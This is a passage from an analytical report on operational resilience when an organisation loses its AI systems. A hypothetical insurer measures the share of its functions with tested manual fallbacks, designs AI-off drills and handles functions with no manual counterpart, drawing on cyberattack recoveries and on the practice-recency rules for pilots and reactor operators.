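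The attacked hospitals coped partly because other hospitals took their patients. An insurer can't send its customers' claims to a competitor, so any claims its staff didn't assess would add to its backlog. If several insurers lost the same AI provider, they would all be looking for temporary assessors at the same time.

### Shipping and factories

The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told an audience in Davos the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. He said volumes fell by only 20% during that time because employees handled the rest manually. His account may flatter the company, but it provides a rare figure for the output of a large organization working by hand.

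Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, had more uneven results after ransomware struck on March 19, 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that makes shaped aluminum parts fell to about half its normal output and recovered to 70 to 80% after a week, according to the company's updates. But one unit within that division, which makes building components, was still almost at a standstill, and an average for the whole company would have hidden this.

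The BBC reported that long-retired workers returned to some of Norsk Hydro's plants to help run production the old way. The plants recovered partly because of people who weren't on the payroll and won't be available indefinitely. A manager who saw only the recovery in output might conclude that the workforce had kept its skills. Of all these cases, this one best shows why certified headcount needs its own measure.

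After a cyberattack, Jaguar Land Rover couldn't replace its computers with manual work, even though it still had its workers and machines. The carmaker stopped production at the start of September 2025 and began a phased restart only on October 8. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies major cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, much of it borne by suppliers and dealers.

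### How far the older cases apply to AI

Losing AI should be easier in one respect than a ransomware attack, because other systems keep working. The Irish hospitals lost their patient records, email and scheduling all at once, whereas an insurer that switches off its AI keeps its claims database and spreadsheets. It can still look up a policy, find the customer's phone number and send the payment. Judging by tools alone, we would expect the insurer to do better than Maersk's 80%.

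Losing AI could be harder to recover from than losing other computer systems if staff lack the skills to do the work themselves. Many people at Maersk and Norsk Hydro understood the work that the computers supported because they had been making the decisions themselves. AI can take over those decisions. An assessor who has approved a model's proposed payments for five years may have all the necessary documents and still be unable to work out what repairing a damaged roof should cost. Experiments also suggest that people lose skills when AI does the work for them.

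The hospitals and factories also still had most of their staff. Organizations often adopt AI to employ fewer people. If the insurer keeps only 30% of the assessors it once needed, and each works as fast as before, it can reach its minimum of 600 claims a day but can't come near 80% of normal output. It would also have nobody to relieve tired assessors.

The AI losses of 2023 and 2026 don't settle how much these differences matter, because they came so soon after people started using the tools. Pentagon staff had used Claude on classified networks for little more than a year, and most Fable 5 users had had access for three days. The September 3, 2026 outages ended within hours. There appears to be no well-documented case yet of an organization losing AI after most of its staff had learned their jobs with it.

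For now, the insurer can use these cases to decide how long an interruption to plan for, since several lasted weeks and the HSE's recovery took months. Output figures, however, have to come from drills with its own staff. With each result, the insurer should record how long ago the participants last did the work without AI. If a team that stopped assessing claims manually last year processes 600 a day in a drill, the same test could give a very different result in 2030.

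## The share of processes with tested manual procedures

A successful drill in the claims department is no evidence that the insurer could sell policies or answer customers without AI. The share of processes with tested manual procedures shows how much of the organization such drills have covered:

share tested = processes with a tested manual procedure ÷ all processes

A procedure counts as tested if staff have successfully done the work without AI, from written instructions, within a set period. The insurer has a list of its 40 functions but no reliable list of its processes, so it counts functions. A function passes only if staff have tested every process it needs to reach its minimum service level. Claims assessment, for example, wouldn't pass if the only drill covered broken windscreens. All 40 functions stay in the denominator for now, although some may turn out to have no manual way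 of working.

### What counts as a test

The insurer could report anything from 8% to 85%, depending on the evidence it accepts. Each row of the table includes the functions in the rows below it.

| What staff have done | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written a manual procedure | 34 | 85% |
| Talked it through at a table | 20 | 50% |
| Simulated it on copies of real work | 12 | 30% |
| Run it live on at least part of the work in the past year | 8 | 20% |
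| Run it live on all of the work for a set time in the past year | 3 | 8% |

A written procedure shows only that someone once thought about the problem. In a tabletop exercise, staff describe step by step what they would do, without doing it. This may reveal that two teams are counting on the same IT specialist, or that nobody on the night shift is authorized to order the switch to manual work, but it doesn't test whether an assessor can still price a damaged roof without AI.

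A simulation does test that, since assessors work through real files, but it involves no real customers or payments. A live run on part of the work includes both, but it can still miss shortages that appear only at full scale. For example, the IT team might restore access to the original photographs for one group of assessors in an hour but need all day to do it for the whole department.

The insurer uses the live figure of 20% as its headline. One could argue for 30%, because people in a simulation carry out the procedure. Either choice is reasonable if the insurer sticks to it and publishes the other rows too, but the first two rows don't meet the definition.

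*Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for companies that use AI agents, has a similar five-level maturity scale. Organizations at the second level have written emergency procedures for their most important processes. At the third they talk through these procedures, at the fourth they run them from start to finish outside the live system, and at the fifth they use drills to assess their readiness continuously. The scale is a vendor's advice, not a finding about which organizations recover fastest. A company could reach the fourth level without ever serving a real customer by hand.

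### Procedures that exist only on paper

The insurer has 26 functions with a written procedure that nobody has run live in the past year. By Shelby's standard, none of these procedures is yet a control, because staff haven't stayed in practice. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, he calls the fallback "fictional" and the dependency irreducible, regardless of what the firm has recorded in its register.

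This changes the insurer's dependency map as well as its test results. A critical AI component with a manual fallback belongs in Tier 2 of Shelby's matrix. Suppose the underwriting procedure calls for 12 experienced underwriters and only 5 still work there. If the 5 can't reach the minimum service level and there is no other fallback, the component belongs in Tier 1. Shelby wants firms to treat such a discovery as the most serious kind of finding.

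Some of the 26 untested procedures would probably work tomorrow, especially where staff stopped using the manual method only recently. But Shelby's standard concerns what a firm may rely on, and an insurer that doesn't know which of these procedures work can't rely on any of them. He doesn't say how often a firm should exercise a fallback, beyond "often enough to remain viable", or what result would be good enough.

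AWS describes two ways written procedures can fail. Nobody updates them, so they refer to retired systems and to people who have moved on, or the organization stores them in a system that depends on the AI they are supposed to replace. An insurer whose staff find every document through an AI search tool could have 34 excellent procedures and be unable to open any of them when the tool is down. The insurer could avoid this cheaply by keeping printed copies.

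### Weighting by criticality

Of the 8 functions that the insurer has run live, only one is critical. The managers started with work where mistakes would do little harm, which is understandable, but it makes 20% look better than it is. One remedy is to give each critical function a weight of w and every other function a weight of 1:

weighted share = (w × critical functions tested + other functions tested) ÷ (w × 10 + 30)

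If critical functions have a weight of 3, the share is (3 + 7) ÷ 60, or about 17%. If they have a weight of 10, it is 17 ÷ 130, or 13%. If all 8 tested functions had been critical, the shares would have been 40% and 62%.

The weighted figure is more informative than the plain one, but it depends on a weight that nobody can really justify, and a manager who dislikes the result can ask for a different weight. Reporting two shares is simpler. The insurer has tested 1 of its 10 critical functions (10%) and 7 of the other 30 (23%), so readers can see what to test next.

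### How power grids and pipelines test their fallbacks

Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout the grid has to restart from the few generators that can start without outside power. Engineers call this a black start. Grid operators rarely need one, and they can't black out a region to practise.

Grid operators physically test parts of their restoration plans, but they check the whole plan mostly on paper or by computer. NERC's *EOP-005-2*, an earlier version of the North American standard for restoring the grid, required a test of each black-start generator at least once every three calendar years. NERC's *EOP-005-3*, the version that FERC, the US energy regulator, lists as approved, requires grid operators to verify at least every five years that the whole plan works. They may use simulations, tests or an analysis of real events. They also have to keep the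 plan in both their main and backup control rooms.

The 2016 blackout in South Australia shows why fallbacks are tested. A generator contracted to help restart the Torrens Island power station failed to do so. Otherwise, Torrens Island would probably have had clearance to restart about an hour earlier, according to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017). Most registers would have counted the generator's service as a fallback because it was in the plan and under contract.

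Some black-start units also failed after the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Two blackouts aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, but they show that equipment kept only for restarting a grid can fail when it's needed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, includes black-start capability, testing and communication among its areas for improvement. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the proposal is to test every three years, or after significant changes to the systems that regulate voltage or protect equipment.

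The insurer should copy the second half of that rule. A test passed in March is weak evidence in October if the insurer has since replaced its claims software or lost half the team, even though the test is less than a year old.

#### The pipeline rule

US rules for oil and fuel pipelines come closer to requiring a test of manual operation. *Control room management*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires pipeline companies to test an internal communication plan for running the pipeline manually and safely. They must do so at least once each calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests.

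Ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, and the company shut its pipeline down for several days. A year later, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial $846,300 under the rule. It alleged that Colonial hadn't tested its communication plan at six locations and so wasn't prepared for a manual restart, which could have delayed the pipeline's return.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins disputed this reading in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm pointed out that the rule requires only a communication plan, and it doubted that anyone could run such a complex pipeline by hand. It also argued that keeping a pipeline shut may be safer while intruders might be able to control it. The first point shows how the ratio could mislead, because a company could test only its phone lists each year and report a tested plan for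 manual operation without ever having run its pipeline by hand.

### Running an AI-off drill

The next critical function for the insurer to test is claims assessment. The insurer has to settle the details of the drill beforehand, including the pass mark, because managers who choose the pass mark afterward will tend to choose one the team met.

#### Scope and duration

The first drill covers a tenth of the work. One team gets 200 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day, picked at random so that it doesn't get all the windscreen claims. A tenth of the minimum service level is 60 claims a day.

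The drill lasts 72 hours, which allows 24 hours for the expected changeover and two full days of operating at the minimum level to confirm it. A one-day drill could end before the team knew whether the changeover had worked.

#### Notice

Staff should know about the first drill in advance, since its main purpose is to find mistakes in the procedure. An announced drill also resembles a planned exit, so its time should be recorded with the figures for planned exits. Later drills should be unannounced if the insurer wants to know how it would handle an outage. Only the person running the drill, the IT staff who switch off the AI and a manager who can stop the exercise need to know about those in advance.

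#### What staff may use

The assessors keep their telephones, the policy wording and their ordinary software, including the old fraud rules. They lose the three models, any chatbots on their phones and the AI features in ordinary programs, such as drafted email replies and summaries of search results. IT staff should give up their coding assistants too, because in a complete loss of AI they would have to restore everyone's access without them.

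A drill needs a rule for whether staff may use material the AI produced beforehand. In an ordinary outage, assessors could still read the previous day's claim summaries, so a drill that simulates an outage can allow them, but one that simulates the insurer losing trust in the AI has to hide them.

Switching the models off completely gives the best evidence. A gentler method leaves them running but shows their output only to the person in charge, who can step in if the fraud model flags a very large payment. Because the models are still working, however, this method would not reveal hidden dependencies on them.

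#### Passing, failing and stopping

The team passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- it reaches 60 claims a day within 24 hours and stays there for two full days;
- it gets no more than 5% of its assessments wrong, according to a second assessor who checks a random sample;
- it takes claims in order of urgency and doesn't put the difficult ones aside;
- the logs show no AI use.

Customers also need protection during the drill, so a second person approves every payment above a certain sum, and the insurer turns the AI back on if an urgent claim waits more than four hours or the error rate passes 10%. The insurer records a drill that ends early for either reason as a failure, because calling it "incomplete" would leave only the successes in the statistics.

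If a drill fails, the insurer corrects the procedure and runs the drill again. The function counts as tested only after the repeat succeeds. Power Magazine quotes NERC's finding that utilities used what they had learned to improve their restoration plans, computer models and later drills. Failing a drill and improving the procedure as a result may well be more useful than passing easily.

### What a few passes prove

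Suppose the claims team passes every drill it runs. If the true chance of failure is p and the drills are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p that would make such a run unlikely, usually by setting that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation overstates the bound when there are few drills, so the table also gives the exact values.

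| Passes in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |

After five passes, the insurer still can't rule out that as many as 45% of its changeovers would fail. If the failure rate were any higher, five passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The 45% is the top of the plausible range, not an estimate of the likely rate.

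To lower the bound to 5%, the insurer would have to pass a drill every month for five years. By then the early results would come from different people using different software. The drills also have to be independent, and ten drills with the same team on quiet Tuesdays provide little more evidence than one. Varying the team, the day and the season adds more information than repeating the same drill.

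Pooling doesn't help much either. The insurer has eight passes from eight functions, which gives an exact bound of 31%. But the managers picked those functions because they were easy, so the bound doesn't apply to the other 32.

An insurer that loses all its AI needs many manual procedures to work at once. If each of its 10 critical functions independently had a 5% chance of failing to switch to manual work, the chance that all 10 would succeed would be only about 60%. The insurer therefore has good reason to drill several functions together occasionally.

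The bound leaves out most of what people learn from a drill. Although drills are a poor way to prove that a procedure is reliable, they are good for finding its faults. The first drill might fail because the assessors' logins expired two years ago, and that one failure is enough to find and fix the problem.

### What drills cost

Customers' claims wait longer during a live drill. The insurer can measure this delay in claim-days, with one claim-day being one claim waiting one day. The table compares two drills with a real loss of AI lasting 19 days, the length of the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026. It assumes that once the AI is back, the insurer can clear 500 claims a day from the backlog while keeping up with new ones.

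| Event | Longest queue | Claim-days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 72-hour drill on a tenth of claims | 480 | 1,000 |
| 72-hour drill on all claims | 4,800 | 31,000 |
| 19-day loss, people take over after 24 hours | 27,200 | 1.0 million |
| 19-day loss, nobody can take over | 38,000 | 1.8 million |

Having people able to take over saves about 800,000 claim-days. If a full drill each year accounted for the entire difference between the last two rows, it would be worth its 31,000 claim-days if the chance of a 19-day loss was above about 4% a year. That assumption favors the drill, since the procedure might have worked without it. If the drill has only a one-in-four chance of finding and fixing a fault that would have stopped people taking over, the break-even chance of a loss rises to about 15% a year. Many managers would consider a 19-day loss less likely than that.

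The small drill is a much better choice. It involves a tenth of the claims but causes only about a thirtieth of the waiting, because a short queue also clears quickly. Under the same one-in-four assumption, it saves at least as much waiting as it causes even if a 19-day loss happens only once in 200 years. Ten small drills would cause about a third as much waiting as one full drill and give the insurer ten results instead of one.

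These sums leave out wages and errors. A full drill produces at least 1,200 manual assessments over its last two days, and at an error rate of 5%, about 60 would be wrong. The small drill produces 120, of which about 6 would be wrong, and a second assessor could check all 120 before any money goes out. Wages matter more if the insurer has to bring in people from other teams, but some of that time is still useful because the assessors settle real claims and get some practice.

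So the insurer should run small live drills often and test the full load on copies of claims, where mistakes waste only staff time. Grid operators do something similar. Neither method tests the whole department serving real customers without AI, and the insurer may decide to try that only once every few years, in a quiet month.

Real outages can supply some of the missing tests. The grid standard lets operators use actual events to verify their plans, and the insurer could count an outage as a test if its staff took over and met the conditions for a pass. But few outages will qualify. All three services that failed on September 3, 2026 were back within four hours, before the insurer's assessors would have stopped waiting for their tools.

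## Functions that have no manual counterpart

The insurer's figure of 20% includes all 40 functions in the denominator. Eight of those functions have no manual counterpart, meaning that people couldn't bring them up to the minimum service level with the insurer's current staff and records. Six are the functions without a written procedure. The other two have procedures on file, but nobody who still works at the insurer can carry them out, so their fallback is what Shelby calls fictional.

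### Why people can't take over

Functions lose their manual counterpart, or never have one, for different reasons. The reason largely determines whether the organization can do anything about it.

#### Abandoned procedures

People used to do three of the eight functions. One is checking the condition of a roof before insuring a house. The insurer's surveyors did this until the company began using a model to check aerial photographs, and then the surveyors left.

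Banks have gone through a similar change on a much larger scale in monitoring payments for money laundering. According to May (2023), HSBC's head of financial crime, the bank traditionally used fixed rules to flag transactions, which staff then investigated case by case. This was manual operation, since the rules were ordinary software and people made the decisions. In 2021, HSBC's UK business started using AI as its main monitoring system. Katkov (2023) reports that each month the system analyzes two years of history, or 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. Staff still investigate what the AI flags, so only the flagging step of the old procedure is at risk. It isn't clear whether the bank has kept its old rules in working order.

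An organization can usually rebuild an abandoned procedure if it can still find people to teach it, but this may be expensive. *When Not to Automate* includes the cost of reintroducing human oversight in its score for each role, and puts this cost at €200,000 in a stylised loan-approval example. The score caps the cost at €500,000, so a €5 million rebuild counts the same as a €500,000 one.

#### Functions automated from the start

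Nobody has ever run online advertising auctions by hand. *What is real time bidding*, by the US privacy organization EPIC, explains that an auction takes place nearly every time someone loads a web page or an app. One company's systems process more than one trillion impressions (chances to show an ad) per day, according to PubMatic's *The AI Revolution Is Increasing the Strategic Value of Scaled Advertising Platforms*. If a person needed ten seconds for each, the work would take about 350 million people on eight-hour shifts, and visitors would have left the page before the ad was chosen.

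These functions have no old procedure to restore, but they may still have a fallback without AI. Ordinary software could run a simpler ad auction with fixed rules, or a website could show ads that it sold in advance. Two of the insurer's eight functions have no manual counterpart. One of them scores customers' driving from data that their phones send every few seconds. No employee could do that, but the insurer could charge everyone a flat premium for a while.

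#### Work that people could do only in small part

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Its systems had to check far more uploads to find them. Worldwide, TikTok removes about 0.5% of what people upload, according to company figures reported by IT-Online. If the rate is the same in the EU, people there uploaded almost 21 billion items in six months, or 115 million a day.

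TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If each checked 1,000 uploads every day of the year, the current moderators would check about 3% of the total, and the 2024 workforce could have checked 5.5% of the same volume. Relying on user complaints instead would be slow, since TikTok removed 99.6% of the offending videos in South Africa before anyone reported them.

Payment fraud screening has an even tighter time limit. Visa processes more than 322 billion transactions a year and authorizes or declines each within milliseconds. If people spent one minute reviewing each transaction, Visa would need about 1.8 million reviewers working every day, and every shopper would have to wait at the till.

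The insurer's remaining three functions have the same problem. Price-comparison websites send it 50,000 requests for quotes a day. It has set the minimum service level at 5,000, but its underwriters can produce only 500 quotes a day.

### What keeping the old rules would change

In Shelby's example, a firm scrapped its rules engine for monitoring payments and kept no other fallback, so it has a Tier 1 dependency on its machine-learning model. If the firm maintained a set of rules, the model would move to Tier 2. The firm would then have to decide how long it could run on rules alone, and rehearse the switch.

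The rules would provide a much worse service than the model. More than 95% of alerts from rules-based systems are false alarms, according to Google Cloud (2023). Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* reports that HSBC measured over 60% fewer false alarms and nearly two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with Google Cloud's AI. These figures come from the company selling the AI, and the first covers the whole industry while the others come from one bank, but they allow a rough estimate.

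Suppose a bank's rules produce 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are real cases. The AI would cut the 9,500 false alarms to 3,800 and raise the real cases to between 1,000 and 2,000, making 4,800 to 5,800 alerts in total. If the bank has only enough investigators for that number, returning to the rules would roughly double their work while they found a quarter to a half as many real cases. The bank therefore needs to keep extra investigators as well as the old rules, or at least have a way to put the most serious alerts first.

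Going back to rules could also delay results. According to Katkov, HSBC's previous system took about a month to do the analysis that its AI completes in a few days. A bank that switched back to a system that slow might wait weeks for its first full set of results.

Rules also go out of date, because money launderers learn to work around them. A bank could keep them current by running them on a sample of recent transactions every month and checking which confirmed cases they miss. This would cost money, and some banks would question the need for it. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes running the old and new systems side by side as an artefact of less advanced testing. It also argues that no single model is the central point of failure, because banks have other controls,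 such as reports from front-office staff and analysts' own searches for particular crimes.

The point about running systems side by side is about testing a new model, not what a bank would do if it lost that model. The point about other controls is more relevant, and a bank could test it by counting what share of last year's confirmed cases those controls found without the model's help. Losing the model would be much less serious if they found 70% than if they found 5%. The Wolfsberg Group itself recommends combining rules with machine learning. Katkov reported in 2023 that other large banks were generally adding AI to their rules rather than replacing them, so many banks may already have part of a fallback in daily use.

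### The denominator problem

If the insurer leaves out the eight functions that have no manual counterpart, its share rises from 20% (8 of 40) to 25% (8 of 32). Testing two more functions would raise the share by the same amount.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these functions out. The measure is supposed to show how well the insurer maintains its manual procedures, and the insurer can't maintain a procedure for scoring phone data by hand. But leaving them out makes the share depend on which procedures the insurer gives up, as the table shows.

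| What the insurer does | All functions count | Functions without a manual counterpart left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 40, 20% | 8 of 32, 25% |
| Abandons four more untested procedures | 8 of 40, 20% | 8 of 28, 29% |
| Abandons all 24 untested procedures | 8 of 40, 20% | 8 of 8, 100% |
| Rebuilds one lost procedure | 8 of 40, 20% | 8 of 33, 24% |
| Rebuilds it and tests it live | 9 of 40, 23% | 9 of 33, 27% |

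In the right-hand column, the insurer reaches a perfect score by giving up every procedure it hasn't tested. Rebuilding a lost procedure would be useful, but it lowers the insurer's share until the test succeeds. A manager acting in good faith who lets an old procedure lapse to save money will see the share rise and may take this as a sign that the saving was harmless.

### Ways to count these functions

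There are at least four remedies, and they give the insurer different results.

| Remedy | Insurer's result | What it rewards | How managers could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the functions as failures | 8 of 40, 20% | Keeping and rebuilding manual procedures | Merge the failures into fewer functions |
| Exclude them but publish their number | 8 of 32, 25%, with 8 excluded | Testing whatever people can still do | Classify difficult functions as impossible |
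| Give partial credit for a reduced service | 8.6 of 40, 21.5% | Building some manual capacity | Add up fragments too small to help anyone |
| Measure the purpose served | 10 of 40, 25% | Finding a simpler way to help customers | Define the purpose so loosely that anything meets it |

#### Counting them as failures

If every function stays in the denominator, abandoning a procedure can never raise the share. But the insurer can't get above 80% without manual methods for the eight functions, and some of them may never have one. Managers who can't improve their score may stop caring about it. They could also merge the eight functions into one called "digital services", which would raise the share to 8 of 33, or 24%. The insurer can prevent this by settling its list of functions before it calculates anything.

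*When Not to Automate* counts a missing manual fallback against automating a role, but only slightly. In one example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback gets a resilience risk of about 0.61. This is below the limit of 0.70, so the missing fallback wouldn't stop a firm from automating the role.

The paper measures "automation debt" as the share of a process's working time that goes to automated tasks, with a warning at 80%. Automating another task can only raise this share, so the measure is harder to improve by giving up manual work. However, the warning disappears if a regulator requires a human in any one of the tasks. In the paper's example, the AI does all five steps of issuing a loan, and the warning appears. When a person has to supervise underwriting, the share is still 80% but the warning disappears, even though that person may not know how to do the other four steps.

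#### Excluding them but publishing their number

Family doctors in England have worked under a rule of this kind. The Quality and Outcomes Framework pays practices partly according to the share of eligible patients who receive certain care, and it lets them exclude some patients from the calculation. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* points out that a practice can exclude a patient because a treatment doesn't suit them, which is good care, or in order to earn more points.

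The evidence on how often doctors abused the rule is mixed. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* described exclusions as a tiny minority of cases and fears of gaming as unsubstantiated. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a later review of reviews, concluded that doctors could game the rule. It also found that patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. So even if every exclusion was justified, the patients left in the calculation were not typical.

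*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* compared practices that left the scheme with those that stayed. The practices that left excluded fewer patients. Counting the excluded patients too narrowed the gap in measured performance, so part of the gap came from the difference in exclusions.

An insurer that excludes functions should expect the same bias, since the excluded functions will probably be the hardest to run without AI. It could have someone outside the department approve each exclusion, then publish the list with reasons. Readers could then put the excluded functions back into the calculation. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* also put exclusions back in, and it cites a typical exclusion rate of around 8% for annual dementia reviews. If the insurer's reported percentage rose from 25% to 29%, readers would also see that exclusions had risen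 from 8 to 12. The weakness of this approach is that people tend to quote the percentage without mentioning the list.

#### Giving partial credit

Under this remedy, a function earns credit for the share of its minimum service level that people have sustained in a live test, up to 1. The insurer's underwriters produced 500 quotes against a minimum of 5,000, so that function earns 0.1. The other two high-volume functions earn 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the eight functions that passed in full brings the total to 8.6 out of 40.

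Partial credit gives managers a reason to build some capacity even when they can't reach the full minimum. But ten functions that each reach a tenth of their minimum earn as much credit as one that reaches all of it, even though all ten give customers inadequate service. Partial credit also tempts managers to lower the minimum. If the insurer cut it from 5,000 quotes to 1,000, its credit would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 even though it produced no more quotes than before.

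UK rules offer a better use for the same information. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, lets firms set an impact tolerance as a minimum percentage of normal capacity that they will maintain for a given time. Because this is a threshold, ten small partial results can't add up to a pass. The insurer could publish the partial results in a separate column and exclude them from the total.

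A reduced service can also be worse than none. If TikTok's moderators checked 3% of uploads and the rest reached viewers unchecked, it would be strange to count this as 3% of a moderation service.

#### Measuring the purpose served

The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a business service by the specific outcome it delivers to someone outside the firm. By this logic, whether customers still get what they need matters more than whether people can repeat what the AI does. Customers need cover at a known price, and a flat premium provides that even if the insurer can't score their driving every few seconds. Likewise, the insurer can hire outside surveyors to inspect roofs. If it tests both arrangements successfully, it can count 10 of its 40 functions as resumable without AI.

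That is the same 25% that the insurer got by excluding the eight functions, but this time it had to run two tests. The danger is that managers will define the purpose too broadly. If the purpose of customer service is to "keep customers informed", a recorded message saying that the office is closed would pass. The insurer should define the purpose and its minimum service level before designing the substitute, preferably with someone who handles customers' complaints.

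Counting the functions as failures seems best for the headline figure, because under each of the other three remedies the insurer could improve the figure by giving something up or redefining success. A successful substitute is still valuable, and the insurer should report it separately.

### Stopping a function safely

Some functions may be best left off until the AI returns. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have systems for reaching a safe state. In finance, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority warns that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure its data are correct. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of waiting for a full repair.

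The insurer has to decide what "off" means for each function. A screening system can stop by letting everything through or by blocking everything. For card payments, letting everything through invites fraud, and blocking everything leaves people unable to buy food or fuel. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that once a system has declined a legitimate payment, correcting the model later can't undo the harm to the customer.

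Holding back new videos is easier to reverse. TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and restored about 8.8 million. Across all platforms, companies reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in the EU in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). If TikTok lost its moderation AI, it could pause new uploads and keep existing videos available, though this would hurt people who needed to post something urgent, such as a flood warning.

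The insurer's quotes for comparison websites are another candidate. Customers can buy from a competitor, and a wrong price could commit the insurer to a bad contract for a year. A shutdown should count as a tested fallback only if it meets several conditions:

- The insurer can explain why stopping does less harm than a reduced service.
- Staff have carried out the shutdown live within the past year, from written instructions.
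- They have dealt with unfinished work, such as customers who have paid but don't yet know whether they are covered.
- Urgent cases have another route. Someone whose policy expires at midnight can reach a person by phone.
- The insurer has set a maximum time for the function to stay off, within its impact tolerance.
- Staff have also restarted the function and cleared whatever had built up.

Even a shutdown that meets all of these conditions can hide a loss of service. If 1% of the 50,000 daily requests normally lead to a sale, the insurer loses 500 sales a day while its quotes are off, or 9,500 over 19 days. If shutdowns counted the same as manual operation, an insurer could rehearse switching off all 40 functions and report 100%, although customers would get no service from any of them.

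The insurer can avoid this by keeping shutdowns out of the share of functions that people can run. If it has successfully tested shutdowns for three functions, for example, it would report that people can run 8 of its 40 functions, that 2 have a tested substitute, that 3 can stop safely, and that 27 have no tested fallback. It should also state the maximum time each shutdown can last. A well-run shutdown that lasts too long still breaches the impact tolerance, and the FCA expects firms to notify it of any such failure. Claims assessment shouldn't count as a function that can stop safely, because claims would go unpaid however orderly the shutdown was.

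## How aviation and nuclear power keep manual skills current

Claims assessment has to continue without AI, so the insurer needs assessors who can still do the work manually. Airlines and nuclear power plants have faced a similar problem for decades, because automation does much of their routine work and people have to take over when it fails. US regulators set recency rules, which let pilots and reactor operators use a qualification only if they have practiced within a set period, instead of leaving employers to decide whether they have practiced enough.

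### The rules for pilots

An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of airplane they are about to fly. Takeoffs and landings in an approved full flight simulator count. The rule, in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, covers both captains and first officers. If a pilot hasn't met this requirement, the airline may not use them and they may not fly.

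A pilot who falls short has to make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who is authorized to test other pilots. They must include:

- a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine;
- a landing using the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide the airplane to the runway, in the poorest conditions the airline's authorization allows;
- a landing to a full stop.

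The check pilot can add maneuvers before certifying that the pilot is proficient. If the check takes place in a simulator, a qualified person must sit in every crew position, and nobody may use the feature that instantly moves the airplane.

The general rule for pilots, eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, also requires three takeoffs and landings in the 90 days before a pilot carries passengers. The pilot must have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". A pilot who has lapsed can usually catch up by flying in daylight with no passengers, and doesn't need a check pilot.

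Pilots must meet a separate requirement to fly on instruments, for example through cloud. In the previous six calendar months, they must have flown six instrument approaches, practiced holding (circling in an assigned place while waiting), and intercepted and tracked courses with electronic navigation. Simulator practice counts too. A pilot who has been out of date for more than six months must pass a proficiency check with an examiner, an authorized instructor or another approved person. Airline captains are exempt from all of these requirements on their airline's flights if they meet the airline rules instead.

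The general rule also covers night vision goggles. Among other tasks, the pilot has to switch three times from flying with the goggles to flying without them and back again. This is relevant to AI because pilots have to practice the changeover itself. They must have done these tasks within the past two months to carry passengers, or within the past four months otherwise.

### The rules for reactor operators

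A nuclear operator's license also depends on recent work. eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. Operators of research reactors and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter.

Operators who fall short must work 40 hours in the position they are returning to, under the direction of a licensed colleague. During that time they tour the whole plant and complete all the required shift turnovers, in which one crew hands over to the next. A representative of the plant's owner then certifies that they have done this and that their qualifications are current.

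Operators also have to requalify, however many shifts they work. Under eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, each plant runs a training program of up to 24 months, then promptly starts it again. Operators take a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test to show they can perform a sample of their duties.

The standard program lists 27 control operations and plant events. Operators practice 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, as far as they apply to the plant's design. The annual list includes manually changing the reactor's power by at least 10% and losing the electricity supply. The two-year list includes the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can use a simulator to practice whatever they don't do at the plant, and senior operators get credit for directing others.

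Not every operator necessarily practices all 27 items on the list, because the nuclear regulator, the NRC, can approve a different program if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of operators' jobs.

### The common parts of a recency rule

These rules have five parts in common, although they don't all contain every part themselves.

| Part | Airline pilot | Pilot flying on instruments | Reactor operator |
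|---|---|---|---|
| A countable act | 3 takeoffs and landings | 6 approaches, plus holding and tracking | 7 or 5 shifts, depending on their length |
| A time window | Past 90 days | Past 6 calendar months | Each calendar quarter |
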